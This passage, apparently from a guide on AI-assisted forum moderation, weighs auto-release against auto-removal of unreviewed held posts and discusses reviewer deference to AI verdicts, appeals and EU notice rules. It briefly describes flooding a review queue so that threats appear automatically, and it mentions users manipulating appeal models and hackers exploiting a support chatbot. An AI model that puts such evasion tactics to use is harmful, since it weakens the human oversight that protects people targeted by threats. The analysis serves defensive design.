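Meta kept the practice after the Board criticized it and asked for more reviewers. In its reply, updated in October 2024, Meta still describes "cascading", which lets the previous decision stand if nobody reviews a post within a certain time, as a key way to avoid a backlog in the general queue. Cascading shortens the queue only by dropping posts that nobody has reviewed. Meta also said it would explore the same method for the list-based queue when volumes spike.

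The owner of each YouTube channel can approve, remove or ignore held comments. According to YouTube's *Learn about comment settings*, the platform keeps these comments for up to 60 days and doesn't show them publicly unless the owner approves them. Social Media Today reported that YouTube once tested deleting held comments after 60 days if the owner did nothing. Whether or not YouTube still does this, readers never see an ignored comment, so the effect is the same as automatic removal.

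This default suits owners who don't want to read spam, but it also lets an owner keep a fair criticism hidden by doing nothing. Comments that viewers report as spam may also be held. According to YouTube's *Manage spam in comments*, these appear toward the bottom of the owner's list, where a busy owner is least likely to reach them.

Twitch, a live-streaming site, tells developers that its AutoMod tool catches risky chat messages before they appear and that moderators then approve or deny them. Twitch's *Subscription Types* describes notices that tell a user when AutoMod has caught a message and when the message's status changes. According to an undated, unofficial answer in the developer-forum thread *Allowing others (aka bots) to use /twitchbot_reject*, messages that no moderator handles "get dropped", just like denied ones. This fits Twitch's own description, in which moderators have to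 act before a message appears. Automatic removal does less damage on Twitch than on YouTube because a live chat message, such as a remark about a goal, means little ten minutes later.

Fera, whose software displays customer reviews in online shops, chose the opposite default. El-Kaake explains in *Auto-moderation Due To Inaction* that a shop has 14 days to approve or decline a review from a verified customer. After that, Fera's AI decides, and if it can't, Fera publishes the review. Auto-release prevents a shop from inflating its average rating by never approving bad reviews. The shop can still decline the review later, but Fera then notifies the customer, who can report abuse. Fera never automatically approves reviews from unverified visitors.

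The channel owner and the shopkeeper have the same conflict of interest, since the held comment or review may be about them. Fera's rule stops the shop from suppressing a review by leaving it on hold. The rule also carries little risk, because mistakenly publishing a review of an ordinary product, such as a kettle, seldom endangers anyone.

### Who has to act

Copyright law dealt with similar delays long before AI agents moderated forums. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that wants protection from liability must take material down when it receives a valid copyright notice. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the takedown was a mistake. The platform restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the claimant reports that it has sued to stop the uploader.

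If the claimant does nothing, the material therefore comes back. But the uploader has to act first and give the claimant their name and address, which someone who posts anonymously may be unwilling to do. Ten business days is also two weeks, so a video previewing Saturday's match would return long after it was played.

YouTube has a similar rule for Content ID, the system that compares videos with files supplied by rights holders and can block a matching video or redirect its advertising income. If an uploader disputes a match, the claim expires unless the claimant responds within 30 days. If the claimant upholds the claim and the uploader appeals, the claimant has seven days to respond. For comments held for review, however, YouTube keeps the comment hidden if the channel owner does not act.

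Germany's law on upload platforms, in force since August 2021, goes further and keeps some disputed uploads visible from the start. It presumes that an upload is permitted if it combines less than half of someone else's work with other material, and either the extract is very short (up to 15 seconds of film in a non-commercial upload, for example) or the user marks it as legally permitted, as with a parody. The platform must normally keep such an upload available until it has decided on any complaint from the rights holder. An impartial person must make that decision within a week. During that week the law protects the platform from copyright liability for the upload, but the protection ends at the deadline, which gives the platform a reason to decide on time.

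The law makes one exception. A rights holder with a record of reliability can have the upload blocked during the complaint, but only after a person, rather than software, has examined the upload and concluded that the presumption is wrong.

The US Supreme Court explained why restraints need limits in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, and a court convicted him even though the state conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a censor must, within a short and specified period, either license a film or go to court to stop it. The censor also has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the court has to decide promptly.

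The Court didn't trust a procedure that left the exhibitor to appeal the board's decision. Maryland's law set no time limit for the board, and in the one reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the film's owner needed six months to win. An exhibitor's interest in any one film may be too small to justify an appeal. A censor, whose job is to censor, may also care less about free expression than a judge does. In 1971, in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs*, the Court set the "brief" period for customs seizures at 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 days to finish them.

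*Freedman* limits only governments, but its reasoning still applies quite well to a joke hidden by a private forum. The joke's author has even less reason to fight the decision than a cinema owner does, so the forum should have to act to keep the joke hidden.

The reasoning applies less well to severe harm. A copyright claimant knows about the dispute, has a reason to answer and can often recover money for a wrongful release. The target of a threat may not know the post exists, and money can't undo an attack. If the post is released because nobody reviewed it, she loses protection through someone else's failure to act.

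### Whether a missed deadline changes the calculation

Auto-release is also illogical if nothing has changed since the hold. Suppose the agent holds a post at noon because, by the threshold formula, the hourly harm of leaving it up, p × h, exceeds that of hiding it, (1 − p) × c. By one o'clock, nobody has reviewed it. The hour of hiding can't be undone, so only the hours ahead matter. If p, h and c are the same as before, so is the comparison for those hours, and the post should stay hidden.

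This argument doesn't favour auto-removal, though, because keeping the hold open protects readers just as well. It also leaves a chance that a moderator will still reach the post. The only advantages of auto-removal are that it shortens the queue and, if the forum handles it properly, gives the author a decision to appeal. So when nothing has changed, the post should stay hidden and someone else should review it.

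Expired posts may not be typical of held posts, because the order of review affects which ones expire. If moderators start with the posts most likely to be permitted, as the previous section suggested, those left at the deadline are more likely than average to be violations. If they start with the most dangerous posts, those left are milder. The owner should therefore have someone check a sample of expired posts before choosing a rule for them.

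The calculation can change while a post waits. A threat about Saturday is usually less dangerous by Sunday, though a posted home address is not. If h for the football reply falls from 20c to 0.5c once the match is over, the threshold rises from about 5% to 67%, and the reply, with its invented score of 50%, should be restored. But the joke has also lost most of its value by then, and if h and c shrink in proportion, the threshold doesn't change.

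The author's loss can also grow. Most posts lose readers with time, so each further hour of hiding does less harm, but a warning that the road to the ground is closed tonight matters more as kick-off approaches. Suppose the agent estimates a 30% chance that the warning is a hoax. At noon h is 4c, so the threshold is 20% and the agent holds the warning. By late afternoon the loss from an hour of hiding has quadrupled, so h equals c and the threshold is 50%. The warning should then go up even if nobody has checked it. It would be better still if the software detected the time of the match and set the review deadline well before it.

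Distrust of the agent's percentages is a weaker reason than it seems. If the true chance of a violation is below the threshold, the agent shouldn't have held the post in the first place, and the remedy is to hold fewer posts. But sometimes an owner has no usable estimate of p at all, for example in the first week of a new rule, and may simply want to limit the damage in the worse of the two cases. Suppose people read a thread for L hours, and the agent hides a post for t hours and then releases it. If the post was permitted, the hold did c × t of needless harm. If it was a violation, the release does h × (L − t). The larger of these is as small as possible when the two are equal, which gives

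t = L × h / (c + h)

If L is 24 hours, a value made up for illustration, t is 12 hours when h = c, just under 5 hours for mild insults (h = c/4), and almost 23 hours for threats (h = 20c). So a temporary hold followed by auto-release makes sense for an owner who has no idea of p, even if nothing about the post changes. The formula assumes that readers arrive evenly, so the times would be much shorter in the match thread, where half of the readers come within twenty minutes.

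The owner can estimate p from moderators' past decisions. If moderators released 97 of the last 100 posts held under the threat rule, about 3% of the unreviewed posts held under that rule are likely to be violations. That is below the 5% threshold, so auto-release would be right even for threats, though a few hundred reviews would give a more reliable estimate.

The Oversight Board made a similar proposal, that Meta use trends in overturn rates to decide how soon to fall back on the original decision and what to do with a post in the meantime. Meta agreed to study overturn rates but refused to let them influence new decisions, because that could create "an assumption of a violation before the review". This is a good reason not to tell reviewers how likely a decision is to be overturned, but a poor reason to ignore overturn rates when no review will take place, because enforcing the first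 decision already assumes a violation. In the general queue in 2022, that assumption was wrong for most of the posts that were reviewed.

### Auto-release as a reason to hire

A more practical argument for auto-release is that it gives the platform's owner a reason to pay for reviewers. If the owner halves the number of moderators, threats start to appear and members complain loudly, whereas under auto-removal the forum stays quiet and a few authors are annoyed. The German law's one-week limit similarly gives platforms a reason to decide.

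But the targets of those threats suffer first, and they had no say in the staffing. The pressure may not work either. Posts in Meta's list-based queue stayed visible until someone reviewed them, yet Meta still let a backlog build up. It cleared the backlog after public criticism from the Oversight Board. According to the Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta reported that 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023 took 96% less time to resolve than in the previous half-year. This suggests that Meta could have avoided the backlog, but that leaving violations visible wasn't enough to make it do so.

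An owner can create similar pressure without exposing anyone to threats. The forum can publish the number of expired holds every month, and the software can stop making new holds under the milder rules whenever more than, say, 5% of the previous day's holds expired. An understaffed forum then loses some of its power to hide posts, starting with those where hiding matters least.

### Ninety violations or a hundred permitted posts

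At its loose threshold, the invented forum holds 948 posts a day, of which 450 are violations and 498 are permitted. If 20% of each group expire without review, auto-release would expose readers to about 90 violations a day, while auto-removal would delete about 100 permitted posts a day, or some 36,000 a year.

The two rules mishandle almost the same number of posts, so the choice between them depends mostly on how severe each kind of mistake is. Each hour after the deadline, auto-release does 90h of harm and auto-removal does 100c, so auto-release is better only if h is less than about 1.1c.

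Limited reach falls in between. Suppose that folding a post behind a notice reduces the harm of a violation to a tenth, because few people open it, and that a permitted post keeps 40% of its value, because the people already in the conversation do open it. The table uses invented figures to show the harm per hour for these 190 posts, counting one hour of hiding one permitted post as 1.

| Expiry rule | Mild insults (h = 0.25c) | Gory pictures (h = 2c) | Threats (h = 20c) |
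|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-release | 23 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Release with limited reach | 62 | 78 | 240 |
| Auto-removal | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With these assumptions, limited reach is best when h is between about 0.7 and 4.4 times c. This is only because the notice reduces harm more than it reduces value. If harm and value both fell to a tenth, limited reach would be a mixture of the other two rules and could never beat the better of them.

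A notice works best when people can tell from it whether the hidden content will bother them. "Photo of a leg injury" lets squeamish members scroll past while others discuss the tackle that caused it. But the target of a threat will probably open the post anyway, and a home address can lead to harm if even one determined person reads it. On platforms that rank posts, owners can also slow a post's spread.

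The result for mild insults points to an earlier mistake in choosing which posts to hold. When h is 0.25c, the threshold for a hold is 80%, so an agent with well-calibrated scores should not have a queue in which only 47% of posts are violations. If auto-release looks best for a whole category of held posts, the agent is probably holding too many of them. Raising the threshold also helps the authors whose posts get a review on time.

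Escalation can avoid most of this harm with a modest amount of extra work. At two minutes each, 190 reviews take a little over six hours a day. If the second reviewer needs another hour to reach a post, the 100 permitted posts lose only the audience they would have had in that hour, rather than all of their remaining audience. The second reviewer should come from outside the overloaded team, such as from a rota of trusted members in another time zone. Meta could send posts in its general queue to outsourced reviewers or a more senior team, but mostly when there was spare capacity, which there rarely is in a surge. Meta has since promised contingency plans for surges that would make it miss its review targets.

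For a forum like the invented one, these defaults seem reasonable:

| Held post | What happens when the window closes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A direct threat | Escalate by phone; if that fails, keep it hidden and review it again after any date it mentions | One missed threat can outweigh many hidden jokes |
| A home address | Escalate; if that fails, auto-removal | The danger doesn't fade, and the author can post again without the address |
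| An intimate image reported by the person shown | Escalate; if that fails, auto-removal | Each view adds harm, and a legal deadline may apply |
| A gory picture | Release with limited reach | A notice lets readers choose |
| Suspected spam from a new account | Auto-removal | It is very likely to be spam |
| Suspected spam from an established member | Auto-release | It is more likely to be a mistake, and real spam does little harm |

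Auto-removal should only keep the post hidden. It shouldn't count as a strike, and the forum should tell the author that nobody reviewed the post. The forum should also pause review deadlines if its review software breaks down. In an eight-hour overnight outage, all of the roughly 316 new holds could expire instead of a fifth of them, and a general auto-release rule would publish about 150 violations.

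### Flooding the queue

Anyone who knows that held posts reappear if nobody reviews them in time can try to flood the review queue. The invented forum's two reviewers can decide 60 posts an hour and normally receive about 40. If a group posts 80 suspicious messages within an hour, four from each of twenty accounts, the backlog grows to about 60 posts, which is a full hour's work. New holds then miss a one-hour deadline, so the group's real threats appear automatically. The group needs only about 21 more messages an hour to keep the backlog that large.

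Under auto-removal, the same flood harms other members instead. Any permitted post the agent holds that evening is permanently removed. A group that knows which phrases trigger the agent can also provoke its opponents into using them.

If moderators can decide all the posts from one raid together, 80 messages take a few minutes rather than almost three hours. The forum can also limit auto-release to members with some history, as Fera limits it to verified customers. Mistakenly held posts from honest newcomers then stay hidden until a moderator has time to review them. That is probably acceptable during a raid by new accounts, but a permanent rule would make the forum unwelcoming to new members.

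### Holding the same post again

Auto-release doesn't change the agent's assessment of a post, so the agent may hold the post again if the software rescores it after an edit, a report or a model update. Each new hold starts a new review window, so the deadline may not keep the total restraint brief. With a one-hour window, a post could be hidden for almost the whole day in a series of holds, each within its deadline, without any reviewer reading it.

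The forum should allow a post to be held more than once, because an abusive member could wait for the release and then edit in a threat. But it should limit the total time each post can be held, across all holds. A further hold should require something new, such as an edit that changes the meaning or a complaint from the person the post is about, and it should go directly to a moderator. If the author deletes his joke and posts the same words again, the software should treat the copy as the same post and count the time he has already waited toward the limit.

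Logs need to show whether a moderator released a post or it was released automatically when the review deadline passed. Only a moderator's release should protect the post from later reports, because an expired deadline is not evidence that the post was harmless.

### Beating the clock by clicking

A strict deadline can also lead moderators to decide on posts without reading them. Suppose a moderator has 40 posts due in the next ten minutes. A proper review takes two minutes, so she has time for only five. If she spends 15 seconds on each post instead, she can clear all 40, and the log will record them all as on time.

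If the moderator clicks "confirm" on a permitted post, the result is worse than auto-removal, because the forum now has a human decision on record and may add a strike. If she clicks "release" on a threat, it goes back up with a moderator's approval, and later reports may count for less. Either way, the forum's records no longer show which posts nobody really examined.

Moderators therefore need a way to say that they ran out of time. A button marked "not reviewed" can send the post to the expiry rule, and the owner shouldn't count its use against the moderator. The forum can also ask for a second opinion on posts that could do a lot of harm. Meta uses a system that sends some cases to more reviewers until a majority agree, and the number of reviews depends on factors such as how widely the post is spreading and how harmful it could be. On a small forum, second opinions take moderators' time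 away from the rest of the queue, so the owner has to reserve them for the few posts where a hasty decision would do the most damage.

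## Making human review and appeals a real check

A moderator with plenty of time can still confirm a mistaken hold, because the review screen already suggests an answer. When she opens the football reply, the agent has already hidden it, and the screen shows the agent's verdict, score and reason. She can confirm the hold without explaining why, and the reply stays hidden. Releasing it is riskier for her, because if a fight breaks out on Saturday, the log will show that she overruled the software, whereas wrongly confirming the hold will only annoy one member.

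On the invented forum, 498 of the 948 posts held each day at the loose threshold are permitted. Suppose moderators accept the agent's verdict on one held post in five and judge the rest correctly. They then approve the removal of about 100 permitted posts a day, and the agent's recorded precision is 58% instead of the true 47%.

### What reviewers do with a machine's answer

People may adopt a language model's suggestions even when doing so saves no time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) collected more than 7,000 labels from 410 crowdworkers, who worked either unaided or with one of three kinds of AI assistance. Those with assistance became more confident but no faster, and they took the suggestions so readily that the overall pattern of labels changed significantly. The model's measured performance rose when the researchers graded it against the assisted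 labels, so a forum that grades its agent on moderators' everyday decisions will probably overrate it.

Those tasks had several plausible answers, as borderline posts do, so accepting a suggestion wasn't necessarily a mistake. Professional moderators applying a policy they know may be harder to sway. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts as text only and another third with the rule that the post supposedly broke. In the rest, tags marked the offending words and labelled them, for instance as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. To imitate a fallible model, the researchers included 10% harmless posts and attached wrong explanations to another 10%.

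The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds, while the quoted rule saved no time. Neither kind of help changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts, so the moderators don't seem to have deferred to false accusations. But they knew they were taking part in a timed study, and nobody's post depended on the outcome. The researchers also used explanations written and corrected by people, because the best model available at the time was wrong too often.

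Time pressure probably makes reviewers defer more to the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's figure and then gave a final answer. On average they moved about halfway toward the AI's figure, and they seemed to give it more weight when they were short of time. Moving halfway can be sensible when two estimates differ, but a moderator has to either release a post or keep it held. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research finding that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment, so that they concentrate on some kinds of violation and overlook others.

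Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. In an experiment in *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw the opinion of one group of earlier annotators, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of all annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 48.2% with a prediction from a stronger model, but short cues about what the earlier group tended to miss raised accuracy to 60.9%.

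These were crowdworkers too, and the cues corrected a group of people rather than an AI agent. Still, the result is a good reason for the review screen to show evidence that could overturn the hold. For example, "These two members have joked about this fixture since March" gives a moderator something to check, unlike "Threat (94%)".

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The forum can ask the moderator for her own decision before showing her the agent's. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), this helps people rely less on wrong recommendations. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found much the same in clinical imaging, though it also cites one study with only marginal performance gains and another with no difference.

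People who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation may ignore good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* reports that experts who judge first are less likely to use the AI's recommendation even when the AI is more accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests that the gains from judging first can be small because it can improve how much people rely on the AI overall, but doesn't necessarily help them tell when the AI's judgment is better than their own.

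A queue that contains only held posts also reveals the agent's verdict on each one to the moderator, even when the score is hidden. The forum can mix in visible posts that the agent was unsure about and a few that it passed, without showing which posts are on hold, so that permitting a post becomes a routine decision.

The screen can still show a specific question, such as "Is this a threat?", and hide the agent's reason until she answers. If she disagrees with the agent, she sees its reason and can reconsider. On the invented forum, she and her colleagues would disagree with about half of the holds, and ten extra seconds on each of these would take about 1.4 hours a day. *From Evidence to Decision* describes another design, which makes moderators wait 30 seconds for the verdict. That would take almost eight hours a day if they did nothing else while waiting. An urgent alert about a threat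 should show everything at once.

### Second reviewers and test posts

A second moderator helps only if the forum decides in advance what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each moderator wrongly confirms 10% of permitted held posts and wrongly releases 5% of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated. With these invented figures, the outcomes are:

| Who decides | Permitted posts wrongly removed | Violations wrongly released |
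|---|---|---|
| One moderator | 10% | 5% |
| Two moderators, who must both agree to a removal | 1% | 9.8% |
| Two moderators, with a third if they disagree | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring two people to agree before a post stays hidden nearly doubles the number of threats that go back up. The requirement suits account bans better, because the post can stay hidden while the moderators decide about the account. A third opinion reduces both errors, but even a second review of every hold would take another 32 hours a day. The forum could reserve the extra reviews for decisions that lead to a ban or a police report.

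If the second moderator sees the first one's decision, or both see the agent's verdict, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so the table overstates the benefit of a second review in those cases.

Test posts with known answers show whether moderators are really checking the agent's verdicts. The Snapchat experiment is a useful model because it included both harmless posts presented as violations and real violations with the wrong explanation. A forum can show the same test posts to some moderators with the agent's verdict and to others without it. The difference in errors between the two groups measures the effect of the verdict, separately from the moderators' skill.

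If 5% of a moderator's 240 posts per shift are tests, she judges 60 in a five-day week. Suppose half are harmless and she wrongly confirms six of those 30. Her true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, so a week of tests is too short to estimate one moderator's error rate precisely. The tests also take 5% of her time, and she may start to recognise them. Borderline posts make poor tests because they have no known answer.

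### The conversation, the language and the images

The moderator released the football reply because she read the thread. If the review screen shows only the sentence, she has no better information than the agent had. The screen should open with the surrounding conversation and a link to earlier exchanges between the two members. Reading these takes longer, so the owner has to allow for the extra time in staffing.

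A reviewer who knows a post's language can judge it much better than one who relies on a translation. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that, during Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". A reviewer reading that translation would have mistaken an insult for praise. Requiring reviewers to know the language leaves fewer people to review each one, so posts in less common languages may wait longer unless the forum has speakers on call.

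Full context also exposes moderators to more disturbing material. EFF sees sparing them from it as the main benefit of automated moderation, since the work is low-paid and has devastating effects on mental health, but adds that people who train the models face similar material. *HateBuffer* (2025) tests software that protects moderators by changing or concealing hateful wording, but this can remove evidence they need. Participants often relied on explicit expressions to recognise hate speech, and one said she wouldn't have called a comment hateful if its target had been criminals.

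A forum can blur images and hide slurs by default, and let moderators reveal what they need to see. It can also limit how long each moderator reviews violent material before switching to spam, though it must then train more people to review violent material.

### When another AI does the reviewing

If human reviewers often accept the machine's answer, a platform may decide to replace them. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to use each system only after it consistently outperformed current methods. In early tests, the company said, AI caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Under the plan, people would still make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

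Meta made the change quickly. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, writes that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same reporting but dates the replacement of half the reviews to 2025. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that insiders suggested the savings were meant to help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denies.

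Meta defends the change by claiming that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and catch 10% more violations. If this is right, it would be a real improvement for users. But the figures come from internal tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no description of what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered, and no independent check.

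A reviewer whose job is to catch another system's mistakes should also be judged on those mistakes, not on average accuracy. Suppose a first model wrongly flags 1,000 permitted posts. Human reviewers who misjudge 10% of them leave 100 wrong flags in place. A second model that makes 13% fewer mistakes than people on average leaves 87, but only if it does as well on these posts as on others. If it misreads the same jokes and dialects as the first model in half of the posts, it leaves 500. Meta could answer this objection by publishing how often its AI and its human reviewers each correct the same set of wrong flags.

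heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on people's past decisions in appeals. If those people had deferred to earlier software, the models may have learned to do so too.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the automated tools handle nuance poorly. According to Infobae, they also said that some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size, and that it had become much harder to reach someone who could reverse a decision, even for users who knew somebody inside the company. Meta rejected accusations of political bias and pointed out that users can appeal.

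The employees spoke anonymously and gave no error rates. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. This count is also limited evidence, because it includes only incidents the group could document, AI may not have caused all of them, and some of the decisions may have been correct. Of the 296 incidents with a reported appeal, the group could document a reply in only 98.

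Meta and its employees may well both be right, since Meta is talking about the average post and the employees about what happens after a mistake. Meta can evidently provide fast human review when it has to, but a teacher or a restaurant owner has no court order to rely on. Wallace writes that Meta, under pressure from Brazil's electoral court, listed among its measures a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

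### What to tell the author

People whose posts are held often have context that the agent and moderator lack, but they can supply it only if they know what the problem is. Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother in Massachusetts, lost her Facebook account over an accusation of child sexual exploitation. She told Boston 25 News that Meta never identified the post responsible (*‘More than devastating’*). She suspects it was a family photograph with her first great-grandchild, but she can't explain the picture without knowing whether it was the one flagged.

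For the football reply, the notice could read:

> At 2.40 pm our software hid your reply in "Saturday's match" because it may break rule 3, on threats. This doesn't count as a strike. No person has decided yet, but a moderator will look at it, usually within 15 minutes and by 3.40 pm at the latest. If it was a joke or a quotation, you can tell the moderator here.

The author should get this notice as soon as the hold begins. If the deadline passes, a second message should explain what happened under the expiry rule. When a moderator decides, a third should give the outcome and the reason and, if the content was removed, explain how to appeal.

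A stated deadline can backfire. WordPress.org, the support and community site for the WordPress publishing software, used to tell people that it would review a held forum post "within 72 hours". In *Support Theme*, a change request from about eight years ago, SergeyBiryukov explains that users fixated on the number and missed that it was the longest expected wait. The new notice said a moderator would review the post manually and gave no timeframe.

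This rests on the support team's impression, and the request gives no complaint figures from before and after the change. The new wording may have been less alarming, but it also left authors unable to tell a normal delay from a forgotten post. Giving the usual wait first and the deadline second lets them tell the difference, but the usual wait must be accurate. On the invented forum, 15 minutes is right with two reviewers on duty day and night, and badly wrong with a single day shift.

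In the European Union, the law requires much of this notice. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) requires hosting services to give a *statement of reasons* when they restrict a post because it is illegal or breaks their rules. The duty covers any restriction of visibility, including a hold. It starts no later than the date of the restriction, so a platform can't wait for a slow review before telling the author.

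| What the statement must contain | For the football reply |
|---|---|
| What the platform did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries | The forum hid the reply everywhere until a moderator decides |
| The facts it relied on and, where relevant, whether someone had reported the post | The words "you're dead"; nobody had reported them |
| Any use of automation to find the post or decide on it | Software did both |
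| The law or rule at issue, and why the post falls under it | Rule 3 bans threats of violence |
| How to challenge the decision | A complaint to the forum, an out-of-court dispute body or a court |

The explanation must be easy to understand and as specific as reasonably possible. The duty doesn't cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so a forum needn't send an explanation to every spam account. It also doesn't apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the author. The Act doesn't require the explanation to include a deadline for human review, but a forum should give one anyway.

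### An appeal needs a new look

Article 20 of the same Act requires an online platform to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it tells them of a decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must handle complaints promptly and carefully, reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that it was wrong, and give reasons for the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

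Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from the complaint duties, but they must still give reasons. A complaint can concern any restriction of visibility, so the author of a held post can apparently complain before a moderator decides.

The Act doesn't specify how carefully the person must consider a complaint. Someone who spends five seconds confirming the machine's answer might satisfy its wording, but would give the author no real check. To provide one, the appeal needs a different reviewer or new information, preferably both. SMEX notes that in October 2025 the Oversight Board advised Meta not to let reviewers judge appeals against their own decisions.

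The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was its first ruling on a disabled account, and it again addressed appeals. The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face and, in another post, made an unfounded sexual accusation against her. Meta didn't review the threats promptly, and the journalist had to complain to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed only the sexual insult. It identified the threats and permanently disabled the account only after her second complaint.

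The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta's treatment of both people. It said the delay had exposed the journalist to "intolerable risk", and that someone without her connections would have had no recourse. The account holder had also lost opportunities to understand his violations and change his behaviour. Meta had barred the account from live broadcasting ten times, but it had no option to suspend an Instagram account temporarily before banning it permanently.

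The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case that met its terms for submission. Many came from users who had lost accounts without an explanation they understood, and some complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments don't show how common wrongful bans are, because people with a grievance are more likely to write. The Board issued no formal recommendations in this pilot case, but it set out principles for the whole industry. It said users should be able to see the reasons for a ban even after losing their accounts, and their written appeals could carry labels such as "it's satire" to direct a reviewer to the relevant exception. It also argued that running the same inputs through the same automated process is not an effective appeal.

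Board member Michael McConnell says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta is doing more than most social media companies, partly because its AI support assistant helps users see why a post came down and how to appeal.

When Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, appealed TikTok's removal of one of its videos, the appeal seems to have added nothing. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes the video, in which one of its fact checkers gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour" after automated systems flagged it, then rejected the appeal without a meaningful explanation. Full Fact couldn't tell whether a person had watched the video. It published its complaint on 2 April, and by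 7 April TikTok had restored the video and called the removal a moderation error.

Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, had a similar experience with Meta. Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, says Meta accused her of fraud in March and disabled accounts with nearly a million followers. A week later it denied her appeal and ruled out another review. When the newspaper asked about five banned accounts, Meta found that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', two after hackers misused them, and one for a legitimate reason. Meta said that its older AI tools had made all five bans, so the cases aren't evidence against the newer ones. But in both the Hanson and Full Fact cases, publicity led to the correction that the appeal should have produced.

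AI can still help with appeals. In October 2026 Meta's security system wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a day of demonstrations. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that an automated review found the mistake about an hour later; a human reviewer might have taken longer.

A forum could therefore let software release a post quickly when the author's explanation changes its assessment, but allow only a person to reject an appeal. A platform covered by the Digital Services Act would still need staff to supervise those releases, because the Act makes no exception for successful complaints. Some authors will invent excuses or try to manipulate the model, so a person should review threats whether or not the explanation changes the software's assessment. Software that restores access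 to accounts needs stricter identity checks. Infobae reports that hackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot in May to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

### Repairing a mistake

Making a post visible again is the easiest part, provided the forum still has it. Meta told Hanson in its reply that it would permanently delete her information. A forum should keep the post, its images and the replies beneath it for as long as the author can appeal. It should also check that the author regains control. The No Kings page reappeared after about 90 minutes, but the organisers didn't regain full access until 5.33 pm, roughly four hours after the suspension began.

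Lost reach is harder to restore. Treating a released post as new can win back some readers, but No Kings couldn't repeat a day of action meant to encourage early voting. Followers don't automatically come back. Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, told the New York Times that sponsors saw only 500 followers on its account after the ban and doubted that the 17-year-old organisation was genuine. If the forum's message made other members think the author was dangerous, a short public correction can help, as long as the author wants one.

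The forum also has to remove any strike, which may not happen automatically when it releases the post. Full Fact had to complete a quiz about TikTok's guidelines to get its strike removed, and its video was still down at the time. The forum shouldn't require this of an author who didn't break the rules. The correction should also reach the history that the agent reads when it scores the author's next post, and any database that the forum or other platforms would use to block the same image again.

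Later penalties may depend on the mistaken strike. Suppose the football joke gets its author a third strike and a week's ban, and he opens a second account to tell his friends why he has disappeared. The software then bans that account for evasion. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board described losing new accounts in this way. If a moderator later clears the joke, the forum should recalculate his whole record without it, which ends the original ban and removes the grounds for the second.

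## Measuring wrongful holds and late action

A forum can't correct wrongful holds it doesn't know about, and authors report few of them. At the loose threshold, the invented forum holds 948 posts a day, of which 498 are permitted. If one in ten authors whose posts were wrongly held complains, and nobody else does, the owner sees about 50 complaints a day. The owner may then conclude that 5% of holds are mistaken, when the true figure is just over 52%.

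The apparent rate of wrongful holds can also fall without the agent improving. If the owner moves the complaint link to a second page, and the share of authors who find it drops from one in ten to one in twenty, the apparent rate halves.

To find the true rate, the owner can draw 400 held posts at random and have moderators judge them without knowing what the agent or the first reviewer decided. If a share p of the n posts turns out to be permitted, the margin of error is

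1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.525 and n at 400, the margin is 0.049, so in 95 audits out of 100 the result will be within about five percentage points of the true value, however few authors complain. At two minutes each, the 400 reviews take a little over 13 hours. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews.

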